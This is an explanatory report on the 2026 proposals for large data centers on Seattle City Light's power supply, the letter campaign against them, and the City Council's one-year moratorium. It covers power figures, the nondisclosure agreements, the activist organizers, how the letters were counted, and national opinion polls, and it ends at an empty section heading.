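# The 2026 Seattle data center proposals and the letter campaign for a moratorium

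## Background: Seattle's power utility and its existing data centers

In June 2026 the City Council of Seattle, Washington, voted to stop accepting applications for large new data centers for one year. Data centers are buildings full of computers that run websites, cloud storage and artificial intelligence (AI). Residents had learned two months earlier that developers wanted to run five unusually large ones on the city's own electricity supply, and had since sent the city more than 90,000 letters of protest.

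On April 10, the Seattle Times reporter Greg Kim revealed in *Five large data centers eyed for Seattle* that four companies had approached Seattle City Light, the city-owned electric utility, about five large data centers. Together the projects could draw up to 369 megawatts, about a third of what Seattle uses on an average day. Local activist groups put a form letter online, and on April 20 KIRO 7's *Pushback swiftly grows against data center proposal in Seattle* (2026) reported more than 37,000 letters in about 30 hours. On April 30, three councilmembers announced a moratorium, or temporary ban. The council passed it 9-0 on June 9, and Mayor Katie Wilson signed it on June 11.

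### Inside a data center

A data center keeps servers running. Servers are computers that store data or do work for other computers over a network, and they need steady electricity, constant cooling and some protection against power cuts. *Inside One of 18 Data Centers Operating in Tukwila Industrial Park* (2026), from the local news site South Seattle Emerald, describes a tour of a center that the company DataBank runs in Tukwila, just south of Seattle. Its data halls are greenhouse-like enclosures with rows of black racks that each hold up to 30 servers. The one hall open to the visitors had nearly 1,000 servers. Chilled water circulates under the floor, and cold air rises through thousands of tiny holes in it. Four generators, loud enough to drown out conversation, stand outside in a walled yard.

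AI runs on specialized processors that each draw several times the power of an ordinary server chip, so a data center built for AI needs far more electricity and cooling for the same floor space. Training a large model takes thousands of these processors running together for weeks or months, and answering users' questions afterwards takes many more. Seattle City Council's *Councilmembers introducing moratorium on data centers in Seattle* cites an International Energy Agency estimate that data centers of every kind used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. Their use had grown 12 percent a year for five years.

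In a colocation data center, the operator supplies the space, power, cooling and security, and other companies rent room for their servers. Most of the centers in the Tukwila park work this way, and only IBM runs one there purely for its own business. Councilmember Eddie Lin, the moratorium's main sponsor, said in Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* (2026) that Seattle's smaller colocation centers process data for 911 call centers, hospitals, universities and cancer research. The council therefore based its ban on size. Colocation is a business model, though, and a colocation center can be as large as any other.

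### Megawatts, averages and peaks

A megawatt is a unit of power, the rate of electricity use. Megawatt-hours measure energy, the total used over time, so a building that draws 10 megawatts for a day uses 240 megawatt-hours. Typical data centers use about 5 to 10 megawatts, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Who pays for AI?*, and large ones can exceed 100.

Seattle City Light's *Integrated Resource Plan 2026* (2026), the utility's 20-year supply plan, lists 9,853,347 megawatt-hours from its dams and contracts in 2024. Over the 8,784 hours of that leap year, this is an average load of about 1,120 megawatts. Customers' purchases averaged slightly less, around 1,020 megawatts. The peak load, the most the system uses at one time, is nearly twice the average. Seattle City Light recorded 2,027 megawatts during a cold snap on January 12, 2024.

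A utility has to plan for that worst hour, even though much of the equipment and power it secures will go unused in mild weather. Data centers run day and night, so they add to both average and peak demand. The "one-third" figure compares the projects' maximum demand, 369 megawatts, with the city's average load. The same 369 megawatts would be about 18 percent of the January 2024 peak.

The moratorium sets its threshold in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit of electrical capacity, rather than in megawatts. Megavolt-amperes account for all the current that cables and transformers must carry for a customer, including some that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Megawatts measure only the useful part. The two numbers are close for most data centers, so the ordinance's threshold of 20 MVA means a center of roughly 20 megawatts.

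Officials and journalists often convert these units into homes, but their conversions disagree, so megawatts are the safer guide. The council equated 369 megawatts with about 300,000 homes, or some 810 homes per megawatt. The Seattle Times' *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026), an opinion piece against the ban, used nearly the same rate, equating 20 MVA with 16,000 homes. Seattle City Light's *Getting Ahead of Data Center Power Demands* (2026) equated 10 MVA with only 2,000 homes, a quarter as many per unit. That figure may reflect what a house draws on a very cold evening, when electric heating takes several kilowatts. The utility's own sales figures imply about 1,300 homes per megawatt, because its average residential customer drew about three-quarters of a kilowatt over 2024.

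### City Light

Most Americans buy electricity from private companies, but Seattle's residents set up their own utility, Seattle City Light, in 1902, according to the utility's account in the city budget. It is still a department of city government. It is funded by its customers' payments and receives no tax money, according to its *Fingertip Facts*. Because it has no shareholders, there are no profits to absorb rising costs, and customers eventually pay them.

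City Light serves about 983,000 people over 131 square miles. Its territory extends beyond Seattle to parts of Shoreline and Lake Forest Park to the north, parts of Tukwila, Renton, Burien, SeaTac and Normandy Park to the south, and some unincorporated county land. A data center in Tukwila can therefore use City Light's power without being subject to Seattle's building rules.

About 77 percent of City Light's power comes from hydroelectric dams. The utility's own dams produce roughly half of that hydropower, and it buys most of the rest from the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells power from federal dams across the Northwest. The appendices to the supply plan, Seattle City Light's *The 2026 Integrated Resource Plan* (2026), describe the city's own dams. The largest, Boundary Dam, on the Pend Oreille River in the state's northeastern corner, can produce about 1,100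 megawatts at its peak and averages about 415. Three dams on the Skagit River in the North Cascades (Ross, Diablo and Gorge) can together produce about 750 megawatts and average 270.

Including a few small plants, City Light's hydropower capability is 2,048 megawatts, just above the 2024 peak demand, but the dams can run at full power only when there is enough water. Boundary and the Skagit dams normally average about 685 megawatts together, but in 2024 they averaged only about 510. City Light has to buy power to cover the shortfall, and in recent dry years those purchases have helped push up its rates.

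Moody's Ratings' *Seattle (City of) WA Electric Enterprise* (2026), a credit report, describes a long period of flat or slightly falling demand for City Light's power, as greater energy efficiency offset population and economic growth. Management now expects demand to grow moderately because of electric vehicles, electric heating, air conditioning and data centers. But City Light finished the forecast behind its supply plan in late 2024, before the recent jump in data center requests, and the forecast did not include those requests.

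### The data centers Seattle already had

City officials and reporters generally say that Seattle has about 30 small data centers. But when Councilmember Alexis Mercedes Rinck asked the council's staff for the number at a committee meeting on May 11, nobody could say for certain. The website Data Center Map, which the South Seattle Emerald consulted, shows at least a dozen in Seattle, mainly downtown, and another 18 in a single industrial park in Tukwila. Together these make at least 30, so the usual figure may describe City Light's whole service area rather than Seattle alone. Sundberg (2026), in *Seattle Advances Data Center Moratorium, Amid Public Backlash*, is consistent with this and places the 30 in "the Seattle area."

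The existing data centers' power use is also uncertain. Kim reported that the five proposed centers could at full capacity use nearly 10 times as much power as the 30 existing ones, which implies that the existing ones use around 40 megawatts. But 17 of the centers in the Tukwila park have a reported combined maximum of 80 to 113 megawatts. The 40-megawatt figure probably reflects actual use, since Kim noted that customers rarely run at their maximum. If so, the tenfold figure compares the proposed centers' maximum with the existing centers' actual use, and comparing the maximums would give a ratio below five.

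The 17 Tukwila centers are still far smaller individually, averaging 5 to 7 megawatts at full capacity, while the proposed centers averaged 74. Julie Moore, City Light's communications director, told the Emerald that the existing centers had arrived over many years, tended to be small and had long been part of the system. "We are in a different place today," Moore said. The older centers attracted little notice. Outside the Tukwila park, next to a residential neighborhood, the visitors found a small metal sign and heard no hum.

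### Who decides

City Light's staff deal with prospective customers, estimate the cost of connecting them, and draft contracts and rates. The mayor runs the city's departments and chooses who leads the utility. Seattle City Light's *City Light Review Panel Meeting Minutes* record that Mayor Wilson replaced its chief executive with an interim one early in 2026. Another interim manager, Rob Santoff, held the post by June, so City Light had no permanent head throughout the dispute.

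The nine-member City Council has the final vote on electricity prices. Seattle City Light's *City Light Review Panel Meeting Minutes* (2026), from June 17, show the usual process. City Light drafts a strategic plan and the rates to fund it, an advisory panel sends the mayor its opinion, and the proposal goes to a council committee and then the full council. The 2026 proposal included a new rate class (a group of customers on the same price schedule) for data centers seeking new or expanded service above 10 MVA. The council also approves the 20-year supply plan, and did so on June 23, according to Seattle City Light's *How City Light Is Creating Our Energy Future* (2026).

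If the utility were private, the city would have had no such say, because a state commission regulates private utilities' rates in Washington. Sundberg called public ownership "another lever" for limiting data centers. City Light's rates apply to all its customers, including those in Tukwila, which is outside the city limits and not subject to Seattle's land use rules.

A moratorium is a land use measure that temporarily bans a city from accepting or approving applications for some kind of development, which gives the city time to write permanent rules. City of Seattle's *An ordinance relating to land use and zoning* (2026) cites a law that lets a city impose the ban first and hold a public hearing within 60 days afterwards. Seattle's moratorium lasts 365 days, and the council can renew it for six months at a time. For it to take effect immediately, the council had to declare an emergency,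 pass the measure with the votes of three-quarters of its members (seven of nine), and get the mayor's approval.

Under the vesting rule, the city judges a project by the law in force when the developer properly filed the application. If the city spends months debating new limits, developers can file in the meantime and keep the old rules. A moratorium prevents this, but it doesn't affect data centers that are already running.

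### Why developers began to look at cities

Until recently, Seattle had little reason to think about large data centers. Technology companies built them where land and electricity were cheap, which in the Northwest meant farm country. Axios' *Seattle weighs pause on large data centers* names Quincy, in central Washington, and Umatilla, in Oregon, as places where Microsoft, Amazon and others have spent years building. Seattle had the companies' offices and some small server rooms.

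Then the cheap places began to run short of power. Industry experts told Kim that access to electricity had become the main bottleneck. Pat Lynch, who leads the data center team at the real estate firm CBRE, said that cost would always matter but "availability is equally as important now." A developer who gives the two equal weight will pay city land prices if the local utility can deliver the power.

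Seattle was an obvious place for data center companies to ask for power, since it is one of the few large cities that own dams, and in wet years those dams often generate more than the city needs. Asking also costs a developer little. Market analysts told Kim that data center companies propose many more projects than they build, probably to see which utility will offer the best terms. In April, City Light did not know whether any of the four companies would become a customer.

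## The five data center proposals

In April, no company had applied for a permit or asked Seattle City Light for service for any of the five data centers, though news reports called them proposals. The companies had given the utility some addresses and asked what it would take to power a large data center at each one. Jenn Strang, City Light's media relations manager, paraphrased their question as "What would it look like?" in South Seattle Emerald's *The Roundup* (2026).

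### From inquiry to service

The developer chooses the site. City Light "had no say in where," Strang said, and its study covered only the addresses the companies supplied. The utility also signed nondisclosure agreements that kept it from naming the companies or the locations.

Engineers then work out how power could reach each address. Andy Strong, the City Light executive responsible for engineering, said the companies were going through a "cluster study," according to MyNorthwest's *Seattle AI data center boom could strain power supply, raise rates*. In a cluster study, a utility generally examines several requests together, because two data centers on the same part of the grid may need an upgrade that neither would need alone. The study gives each company a very rough cost estimate and, in Strong's words, "some idea if they might want to move forward or not." City Light sent out its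 estimates shortly before April 10, when Kim broke the story.

City Light was still rewriting its contract terms for "large loads," customers big enough to need their own grid upgrades or power purchases. Strong expected the new contract to make data centers find their own power and pay for their own upgrades. So in April the companies had a rough price for the wires but no final terms for the electricity. By April 22 the mayor's office had cleared a large load policy to go forward with the year's electricity rates, according to minutes in Seattle City Light's *City Light Review Panel Meeting* (2026).

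A company formally applies for service only after these steps. Kim reported that the companies would decide whether to apply in two or three months, or between early June and early July. They would also need building permits from whichever local government controlled the site. City Light told FOX 13 Seattle that any of the projects would probably take years.

All five inquiries were at a stage between the cost estimate and the application. Strong called the designs "very preliminary, very speculative." Wilson (2026), in *Statement on data centers*, told residents on April 18 that the city "has not authorized nor permitted any new data centers." That was accurate for these five, but the city had not refused any of them either, because no developer had yet asked for permission.

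Speculative projects can still take up a utility's time. "We only have so many engineers," Strong told Kim, adding that City Light had only so many project managers too. Strong expected the data centers to reduce what the utility could do for its existing customers.

### How much power

The total fell twice within three weeks of Kim's story.

| Date (2026) | Event | Companies left | Sites left | Maximum demand |
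|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 10 | Kim reports the inquiries | 4 | 5 | 369 MW |
| By about April 17 | An unnamed company cancels | 3 | 4 | 317 MW |
| April 30 | Sabey announces its withdrawal | 2 | 3 | 249 MW |

City Light never published the individual sizes, but they can be estimated from the totals. The first company to leave accounted for 52 megawatts. FOX 13 Seattle reported that the four remaining projects ranged from 54 to 120 megawatts, and Sabey's was 68. The four totaled 317 megawatts, which leaves about 75 for the fourth project, so the three that outlasted Sabey's were roughly 54, 75 and 120 megawatts.

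Two of those are ordinary sizes for new data centers elsewhere on the West Coast. According to *Overview of large load trends* (2026) by Ava Energy, a public power agency whose territory includes Oakland, California, most new data centers proposed in that state are 50 to 99 megawatts. Around Seattle, though, even the smallest of the three would be about eight times the size of a typical center in the Tukwila park.

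These figures are maximums. A company asks for enough capacity to run full racks of servers and cool them on the hottest day, but it often uses less. If it rents out space, it may also take years to fill the building. When Ava Energy converts megawatts into homes, it assumes a data center runs at 80 percent of its capacity. At that rate, the original five would draw about 295 megawatts and the last three about 200. Seattle's existing centers seem to run at half their capacity or less, and at that rate the proposed ones would draw even less.

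The full 369 megawatts is the right figure for sizing cables and transformers, but it overstates how much energy the utility would have to obtain over a year.

The total also counted projects that might never be built, because developers shop around for terms, as Kim's analysts noted. A developer planning one data center might ask three utilities for terms. All three would then record a large potential customer, but at most one would connect it. Ava Energy also warns that some proposed projects are never built.

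GeekWire's opinion piece *You Can't Blame Data Centers in Seattle for Our Skyrocketing Electricity Prices* (2026) went further, arguing that land and electricity cost so much in Seattle that large data centers there "simply aren't competitive," and that a moratorium would be a performative stunt. *Seattle's Historic Moratorium Didn't Stop This Data Center* (Krieg, 2026) describes two other large projects, one downtown and one in the industrial district of SoDo, that later entered the permit process just before the ban. They weaken the opinion piece's general claim, since at least some developers thought a city site was worth the cost of an application. The piece may still have been right about the five inquiries, none of which is known to have reached the permit process.

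### The companies and their sites

On April 10 City Light told Kim that the NDAs prevented it from identifying anyone. About a week later Strong named Prologis, Equinix and Sabey to KIRO Newsradio. The technology news site GeekWire repeated the names on April 19. Neither report explained why City Light could now name the companies.

All three put up buildings for other companies to use. Prologis, a San Francisco real estate trust, specializes in warehouses and logistics. According to Miller (2026), in *$220M data-center plan emerges in Duwamish area*, it owns a good deal of industrial property around Seattle, some of it yards or old buildings ready for redevelopment. Equinix, of Redwood City, California, runs data centers whose customers include Amazon's cloud business. Sabey, a family-run developer from Tukwila, has most of its data center projects around Quincy in central Washington.

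Because these companies are landlords, their names don't show who would have used the electricity. Microsoft and Amazon, both headquartered in the area, were the obvious candidates. Government Technology's *Data Center Developers Pull Seattle Plans Amid Opposition*, a reprint of a Seattle Times story, reported that both companies denied being the unnamed developer that canceled. City Light had already named the other three, so if the denials are true, neither company made any of the inquiries. CoStar's *Amazon’s hometown set to become biggest city to ban data center development* also reported in June that Amazon was not among the four.

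Either could still have been a prospective tenant. "It was not Microsoft," Strong told KIRO Newsradio, but he added that the company might have been working with Microsoft and that City Light did not know. Because the tenants are unknown, it is also unclear how much of the power would have gone to AI rather than to ordinary cloud storage and business computing.

Strang listed the locations as SoDo, Boulevard Park and Tukwila, all in the southern part of City Light's territory. Sabey's request was for its existing Tukwila campus. Sundberg reported on May 26 that, after Sabey left, Equinix and Prologis were still considering two sites in SoDo and one in Tukwila. The Boulevard Park site probably belonged to the company that canceled first, although Strang may have used the name loosely for land near the Tukwila border.

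SoDo is the only one of these places in Seattle. At least two, and probably three, of the five data centers "eyed for Seattle" in Kim's headline would have been outside the city limits.

In late April an engineering firm filed separate plans for a $220 million data center at 3625 First Avenue South, at the southern edge of SoDo, on behalf of an unnamed client. The investment firm Carlyle Group owns the land, and Miller (2026), in *Duwamish area data center plan doubles in size*, later identified Carlyle as the company proposing the project. The plan has caused some confusion, but no published evidence shows that it grew out of one of the five inquiries.

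### Why two companies withdrew

The first company canceled within a week of Kim's story. City Light didn't identify it, and news reports gave no reason for its decision. Activists put their form letter online a few days before the mayor's April 18 statement, so the cancellation and the first letters came at about the same time, and it isn't clear which came first.

Sabey told The Seattle Times on April 30 that it had formally withdrawn its 68-megawatt request because the project "did not have a clear path forward." The company said it was aware of the discussions in Seattle, but that "internal design constraints" had made the project impractical. The news came out just before three councilmembers announced their moratorium. By then, city officials had received more than 54,000 messages about data centers.

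This may have been a polite way of giving in to public pressure. Eight days earlier, speakers had also criticized Sabey directly at a meeting of the City Light Review Panel, the citizen body that advises on the utility's rates. Six of the nine members of the public who spoke objected to a Sabey representative having a seat on the panel. Several of them also complained that the company leased office space to U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

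But the councilmembers' planned moratorium in Seattle could not have stopped Sabey's project in Tukwila. City Light's new contract terms were a direct threat to it, since they would apply there too. Both companies had also just received their cost estimates, which were meant to help developers decide whether to continue. Some developers would probably have dropped out at this stage even without the letters. Kim's story gave no figures for the estimates, so it is hard to judge how much they mattered.

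The letters may have made the companies more willing to withdraw, particularly Sabey, which has its headquarters and existing buildings in the area. The only evidence is that the withdrawals happened during the protests.

### The nondisclosure agreements

Many of the objectors also objected to the secrecy itself. The NDAs covered the companies' names and the proposed locations, but City Light could still disclose the number of inquiries and how much power they involved, and it gave Kim both figures.

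Seattle City Light had also mentioned data centers in public before. Its *Strategic Investments for Long-Term Reliability* (2025), a set of slides for a council committee meeting on December 5, lists data centers among the large customers that would require investment in transmission. In January, staff told the Review Panel that data centers were one of the biggest uncertainties in forecasting demand, according to the utility's minutes. Neither document named a company or a site, or gave a number of megawatts.

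*Seattle to pass one-year AI data center moratorium next week* (Morales, 2026) reported that Mayor Wilson, who oversees the utility, said she first heard of the plans from the Seattle Times story. City Light, a city department, had by then studied how to supply a third of Seattle's average load to new customers. Leadership changes may partly explain why she had not heard sooner. Wilson had taken office only on January 2, and by late April City Light was on its third interim chief executive. She would probably have learned of the inquiries within weeks anyway, because the utility was about to send its draft contract terms to her office.

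City Light cited the NDAs as the reason for its silence, but in the coverage that spring it didn't say why it had signed them. Strang defended the utility by saying that developers were approaching utilities all over the country and that this was "not unique to City Light by any means." Developers usually want such agreements because landowners raise their prices and competitors take notice when they learn of a large project. A utility that refused to sign might learn about projects later and have less time to plan for them.

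Nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) are common in data center negotiations. In *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*, Hawkins (2026) reported for NPR from Boyce, Louisiana, where NDAs had hidden a technology company's negotiations with state and local officials. Residents were surprised to learn of the project, and those who objected included a former sheriff's deputy.

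The complaint was sharper in Seattle because the public owns the utility. Several speakers at the April 22 panel meeting asked for more openness about agreements with data centers. Ben Jones of the climate group 350 Seattle told councilmembers on May 20 that people had learned of the plans only through the press. The exact locations of the remaining sites were still secret then, six weeks after Kim's story.

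Secrecy at such an early stage may do harm, even though an inquiry commits nobody and the public will hear about a project when the developer seeks a permit. Under Seattle's vesting rule, residents who first hear of a data center from its permit application may be too late to change the rules for it.

### The three remaining inquiries

Equinix and Prologis were still considering their three projects in late May. When the council voted on June 9, Krieg counted only two of the four companies as having backed out. The companies had expected to decide by early July, but the public record of the inquiries ends with the June 9 count, and neither Equinix nor Prologis is known to have applied for service or withdrawn.

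The moratorium blocks the two SoDo projects for now. Even the smallest of the three remaining projects, at about 54 megawatts, is far above the ordinance's threshold of roughly 20. GeekWire's *This is Seattle's position on AI* described the vote as a temporary halt to projects like the ones that companies had raised with City Light. When the ban ends, Equinix and Prologis could revive the SoDo plans under whatever rules the council has written by then.

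The ban does not cover the Tukwila site. A developer there could still apply for power but would have to accept the large load policy the council adopted in July. Under that policy, as Seattle City Light describes it, a new data center must wait in a queue until the utility has both the power and the equipment to serve it.

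## Who organized the opposition and how the letter campaign worked

Three Seattle activist groups started the campaign against the data centers: 350 Seattle, Troublemakers and the Seattle chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America (DSA). They had been running public meetings about AI since November 2025, nearly five months before Kim's story. Six days after the story, they put a form letter online.

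### The organizers

Ben Jones is the digital and communications director of the climate group 350 Seattle. Evan Sutton belongs to the core committee of Troublemakers and runs a popular Instagram account, @evanyellsatclouds. Lauren Redfield co-chairs Seattle DSA's eco-socialism working group and had already worked with people in Walla Walla, Wenatchee and other parts of Washington where developers had proposed or built data centers.

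All three wanted more than a pause in Seattle. Redfield told KIRO 7 that a moratorium was "the baseline," wanted more scrutiny of how data center proposals come forward, and worried that a ban inside the city would push the buildings into the rest of King County. Jones told Sundberg that 350 Seattle was interested in a county-wide ordinance for the same reason. Sutton preferred to shut down the "hyperscalers" (the few companies that run the very largest data centers) everywhere, but said a pause followed by strong standards would still be "a significant win."

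### The forums and WA-AIR

The groups held three meetings, called People's Forums on AI, over the fall and winter. All were on weekday evenings at Prospect UCC, a church in central Seattle. Admission was free and guests brought food to share. In its newsletter, 350 Seattle (2025) invited readers to the first forum if they were worried about data centers in Washington, or just about "the unsubtle emerging dystopia."

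Seattle DSA, Troublemakers, and 350 Seattle planned their first forum, on data centers, for November 19. In the announcement, *AI People's Forum* (2025), they complained that data centers across the state were drawing enormous amounts of water and energy without public oversight, and asked who benefited and who bore the costs. The second forum, on December 8, was about labor, automation, and surveillance, according to the groups' *AI People's Forum* page for that date.

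The third, on February 2, 2026, was more practical and took place while the state legislature was in session. The groups' *AI People's Forum* (2026) announced discussions on giving up technology companies' products, taking action over AI at work, supporting laws to limit the harm from AI and data centers, and organizing against tax breaks for the industry. The announcement welcomed people with different opinions on AI, although the title, "Resist, Regulate, and Reimagine," strongly suggested that the hosts were critical of it.

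A network called Washington AI Resistance (WA-AIR) grew out of these evenings. 350 Seattle's *Data Center Resistance* lists the three founding groups and the Oil and Gas Action Network among WA-AIR's members. WA-AIR describes its purpose as "responsible governance" of AI and the infrastructure behind it.

The fullest account of the network's early months comes from Common Dreams, a progressive news site. The reporter, Olivia Rosane, belongs to WA-AIR, Seattle DSA and 350 Seattle, which the site discloses in an editor's note. The article is therefore a good source on the organizers' thinking but a weaker one on how well their efforts worked.

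By this account, WA-AIR's first campaign mostly failed. The network supported several state bills on AI and data centers in the 2026 session. Technology lobbyists got most of them weakened, and the bills still died. One of them, House Bill 2515, would have protected electricity customers from higher costs and made data centers disclose their environmental effects, but it never reached a vote on the Senate floor. Councilmember Debora Juarez later said that only one of the nine AI and data center bills Juarez's office had followed became law.

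But the network still existed when the session ended. "That system, those partnerships, those listservs existed before we needed them to," Redfield told Common Dreams. (A listserv is a group email list.) When Kim's story came out on April 10, the groups already knew one another, had spent an evening discussing data centers' use of water and power, and had people to write to. They did not have to start an organization first, which can easily take longer than the six days they needed.

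Apart from their preparation, the organizers benefited from a simple fact Kim had given them, that five buildings might need a third of the city's average power, and from many people's existing dislike of data centers. Even a group with no mailing list might have collected many letters that week, so preparation probably explains the speed of the response better than its size.

### The letter

The form letter went online on April 16, according to Krieg's *Seattle City Council Announces Data Center Moratorium*. It was on Action Network, a website that activist groups use to run petitions, announce events and send mass emails. The groups had also used the site to announce their forums and take sign-ups.

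The campaign's page, 350 Seattle's *No New Data Centers in Seattle*, credits the letter to "Ben J," evidently Jones. It opens by asking whether the reader has seen the Seattle Times story, then argues that the region's water, power and space are already stretched, that data centers raise electricity rates and emissions, and that secrecy agreements have kept the companies' names from the public. Visitors could send the prepared letter without looking up an official's address or writing anything. Sundberg reported that the letters went to Mayor Katie Wilson and the City Council.

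The page called for "a moratorium on data center construction in the city of Seattle." The council could grant this by itself, and quickly if it used an emergency ordinance. But the page also told officials to say no to these data centers "and to any future ones," which amounts to a permanent ban. People who wanted either a pause or a permanent ban could send the letter. The difference mattered less in April than it would when the council had to decide what should follow the pause.

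Some of the page's details were wrong or soon out of date. It said the five data centers would use 30 times as much energy as the existing local ones, while Kim had reported 10 times. It called them AI data centers, although nobody had identified the tenants, and placed all of them in Seattle, although at least two were planned outside the city limits. Its complaint that the companies were still anonymous was out of date by April 21, when Krieg quoted it in *Seattle To Explore Moratorium On Data Centers*, because City Light had already named three of the four.

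Sutton helped spread the campaign with a video. FOX 13's *Seattle mayor responds to growing concerns surrounding data center proposals* reported that it had more than 32,000 views on TikTok by April 18. Sutton told the station that developers wanted Seattle's cheap hydropower, that ordinary people's electricity rates had risen sharply wherever data centers had gone up, and that repeated droughts were making the dams less reliable. Sutton appealed mainly to people's interests as utility customers, saying, "It's going to be their power bills."

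### The counts

KIRO 7 reported that 37,000 letters came in over 30 hours, an average of more than 1,200 an hour.

KIRO 7's page is dated April 20, but the count must be a few days older. The text refers to the Seattle Times story of April 10 as "last week" and the first company's cancellation as "this week," so the station wrote it in the week of April 13. Thirty hours after an April 16 launch would be April 17, which fits with Sutton telling FOX 13 that the total had passed 54,000 by Saturday, April 18.

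In the last count before the council's vote, councilmembers put the total at 98,000, according to a June 9 report by The Center Square, a news service.

| Date (2026) | Total | Reported by | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| About April 17 | More than 37,000 | KIRO 7 | Letters to the council |
| April 18 | More than 54,000 | FOX 13, from Sutton | Letters to the council and mayor |
| April 21 | More than 60,000 | Krieg | Letters to city officials |
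| Early May | More than 85,000 | Krieg | Emails to the mayor and council |
| May 20 | 93,270 | Sundberg, from Jones | Emails to city leaders |
| June 9 | 98,000 | The Center Square, from councilmembers | Residents who emailed comments |
| After June 9 | More than 100,000 | 350 Seattle | Opposition messages |

More than half of the June total had therefore arrived by the campaign's third day. The other 44,000 arrived over more than seven weeks, an average of about 35 an hour. This pattern is common when groups email their supporters all at once. Most people who respond do so immediately, and later reminders and news stories bring in the rest.

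Some news outlets kept using old totals. The Seattle Times still reported "more than 54,000" on April 30, when Sabey withdrew, and other articles repeated that number in June. It was technically correct, but the total was far higher by then. 350 Seattle says the final figure was more than 100,000 messages before the vote, but councilmembers had counted 98,000 on the day of the vote. The group may have rounded up or included messages sent in other ways.

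### How many people wrote

If the form emailed Wilson and each of the nine councilmembers, the campaign's counter could have counted each submission as one letter or as ten. The 98,000 letters could then have come from 98,000 people or from about 9,800.

The number of people who wrote was probably closer to 9,800 than to 98,000. Gadget Review's *The Server Farm Rebellion* reported that Councilmember Eddie Lin's office had received more than 10,000 messages from residents. If each person wrote to all ten officials, Lin's office would have received one form email per person, or about 98,000 emails at the higher estimate. At the lower estimate, a few hundred messages written without the form would have brought the total past 10,000.

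Gadget Review, a consumer technology site, is not an ideal source for this, and its article gave the campaign's outdated total of 54,000. But other figures also suggest that the campaign counted copies sent to ten officials. Jones's 93,270, the only exact count, is a multiple of ten, as a count of such copies would always be. This is only a hint, since one number in ten is a multiple of ten anyway. The campaign also reported 54,000 letters when Sutton's video had only 32,000 views on TikTok. Mailing lists and other social media would have reached many more people, but few campaigns get such a large share of their audience to write to a politician.

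Lin's figure has other possible explanations. Lin represents District 2, one of the city's seven council districts, and the staff may have counted only messages from constituents there. Ten thousand messages from one district would be compatible with about 70,000 from the whole city, but Seattle has roughly 800,000 people, so about one in eleven, including children, would have had to write. Or the staff may have counted messages from anywhere in Seattle, and the other 88,000 may have come from outside the city. That is hard to believe, because the campaign was about a city utility and local groups ran it through local mailing lists.

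Lin's public statements don't establish how many people took part. In the April 30 announcement of the moratorium, Lin said "thousands of Seattleites" had made their voices heard, which would fit a count of people in the high thousands, but on June 9, Lin referred to "tens of thousands of residents."

The evidence does not support reports in The Center Square and Common Dreams that 98,000 residents contacted the city. That figure is a count of emails. Even apart from the question of copies, anyone in the world could use the form, and none of the published totals separates Seattle residents from others. Some of the outsiders would have had a direct interest, as City Light customers in neighboring cities. Two of the totals came from organizers, Sutton and Jones, while KIRO 7 and Krieg did not say where theirs came from. The councilmembers may have counted the emails in their own inboxes or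 repeated the campaign's figure.

Ten thousand people would still be a remarkable number for a local issue, about one in every 80 Seattle residents. Jones told Common Dreams that the council said it had received more comments about data centers than about all other issues in its term combined. This comparison is secondhand, but it is more reliable than the raw total because other groups also send form letters to the whole council, so any multiple counting would inflate their numbers too.

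A form letter takes a minute to send, so even an accurate count of the senders would be weak evidence of how strongly each felt. Testifying in public takes far more effort, and about 50 people spoke in favor of the moratorium before the final vote, according to Common Dreams, in addition to those who had come to earlier committee meetings.

### What opinion polls found

Letter writers select themselves, so opinion polls are a better guide to what the public thinks. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports a survey from March 2 to 18, 2026, a few weeks before Kim's story. In it, 71 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their local area, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed, compared with 53 percent who opposed a local nuclear power plant.

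The poll was national, but some of its results are relevant to Seattle. Opposition was lowest in the West, at 63 percent, and did not differ much between cities and the countryside. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to be strongly opposed, 56 percent to 39 percent, and Seattle votes heavily Democratic. Most people in the city probably did not favor the data centers, although Seattle may be unusual because so many people there work in technology.

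In April, Gallup asked a separate group of people why they favored or opposed a local data center. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources data centers use, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. About a fifth gave economic reasons such as higher utility bills, and a similar share mentioned traffic, population growth and other effects on local life. Most of the remaining opponents objected to AI itself. Among people who favored a local data center, 55 percent mentioned jobs.

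Opposition was also more closely tied to concern about the environment than to concern about energy costs. It was 78 percent among people concerned about the environment and 52 percent among those who were not, a gap of 26 points. For concern about the cost and availability of energy, the gap was only 8 points. Sutton's emphasis on power bills may have mattered less to the campaign's success than it seemed, though bills are a more immediate issue in a city that owns its utility.

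Axios' *Seattle data center ban mirrors wider AI backlash* describes a later poll with a much more even split. Milltown Partners, a firm that advises AI labs and technology startups, surveyed nearly 7,000 Americans in July; 38 percent said they would support a data center near their home and 34 percent said they would oppose one.

The wording and answer choices probably account for much of the difference from Gallup. Gallup asked specifically about data centers for AI, and almost everyone took a side. In the Milltown survey, 28 percent took neither side. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found 49 percent opposed to new local data centers in a survey that ended in March, the same month Gallup found 71 percent. The center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) reports 61 percent opposed in a later survey, conducted between June 16 and July 19.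 A single poll is therefore a poor measure of how many people object, but the Annenberg surveys are good evidence that the number was growing.

Milltown also asked about a moratorium on building new data centers, the question closest to the one before the Seattle council. Forty-nine percent supported it and 16 percent opposed it. Since only 34 percent objected to a data center near their own home, at least 15 percent of respondents supported a moratorium without objecting to a data center nearby. They may have wanted better rules first, the reason Seattle's councilmembers gave for their ban.

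All of these surveys were national. They make it likely that many neighbors who never wrote agreed with the letter writers, but they don't show what share of Seattle residents wanted a moratorium.

Jones thought the letters were about more than electricity. People saw data centers as "the bridge to AI," Jones told Common Dreams, and had few other ways of saying no to it. Someone worried about losing a job to automation can ask the city council to refuse a building, but has no vote on whether a company releases a new model. Gallup's results only partly support Jones's view, since more of the opponents mentioned resources and pollution than AI.

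### The coalition letter

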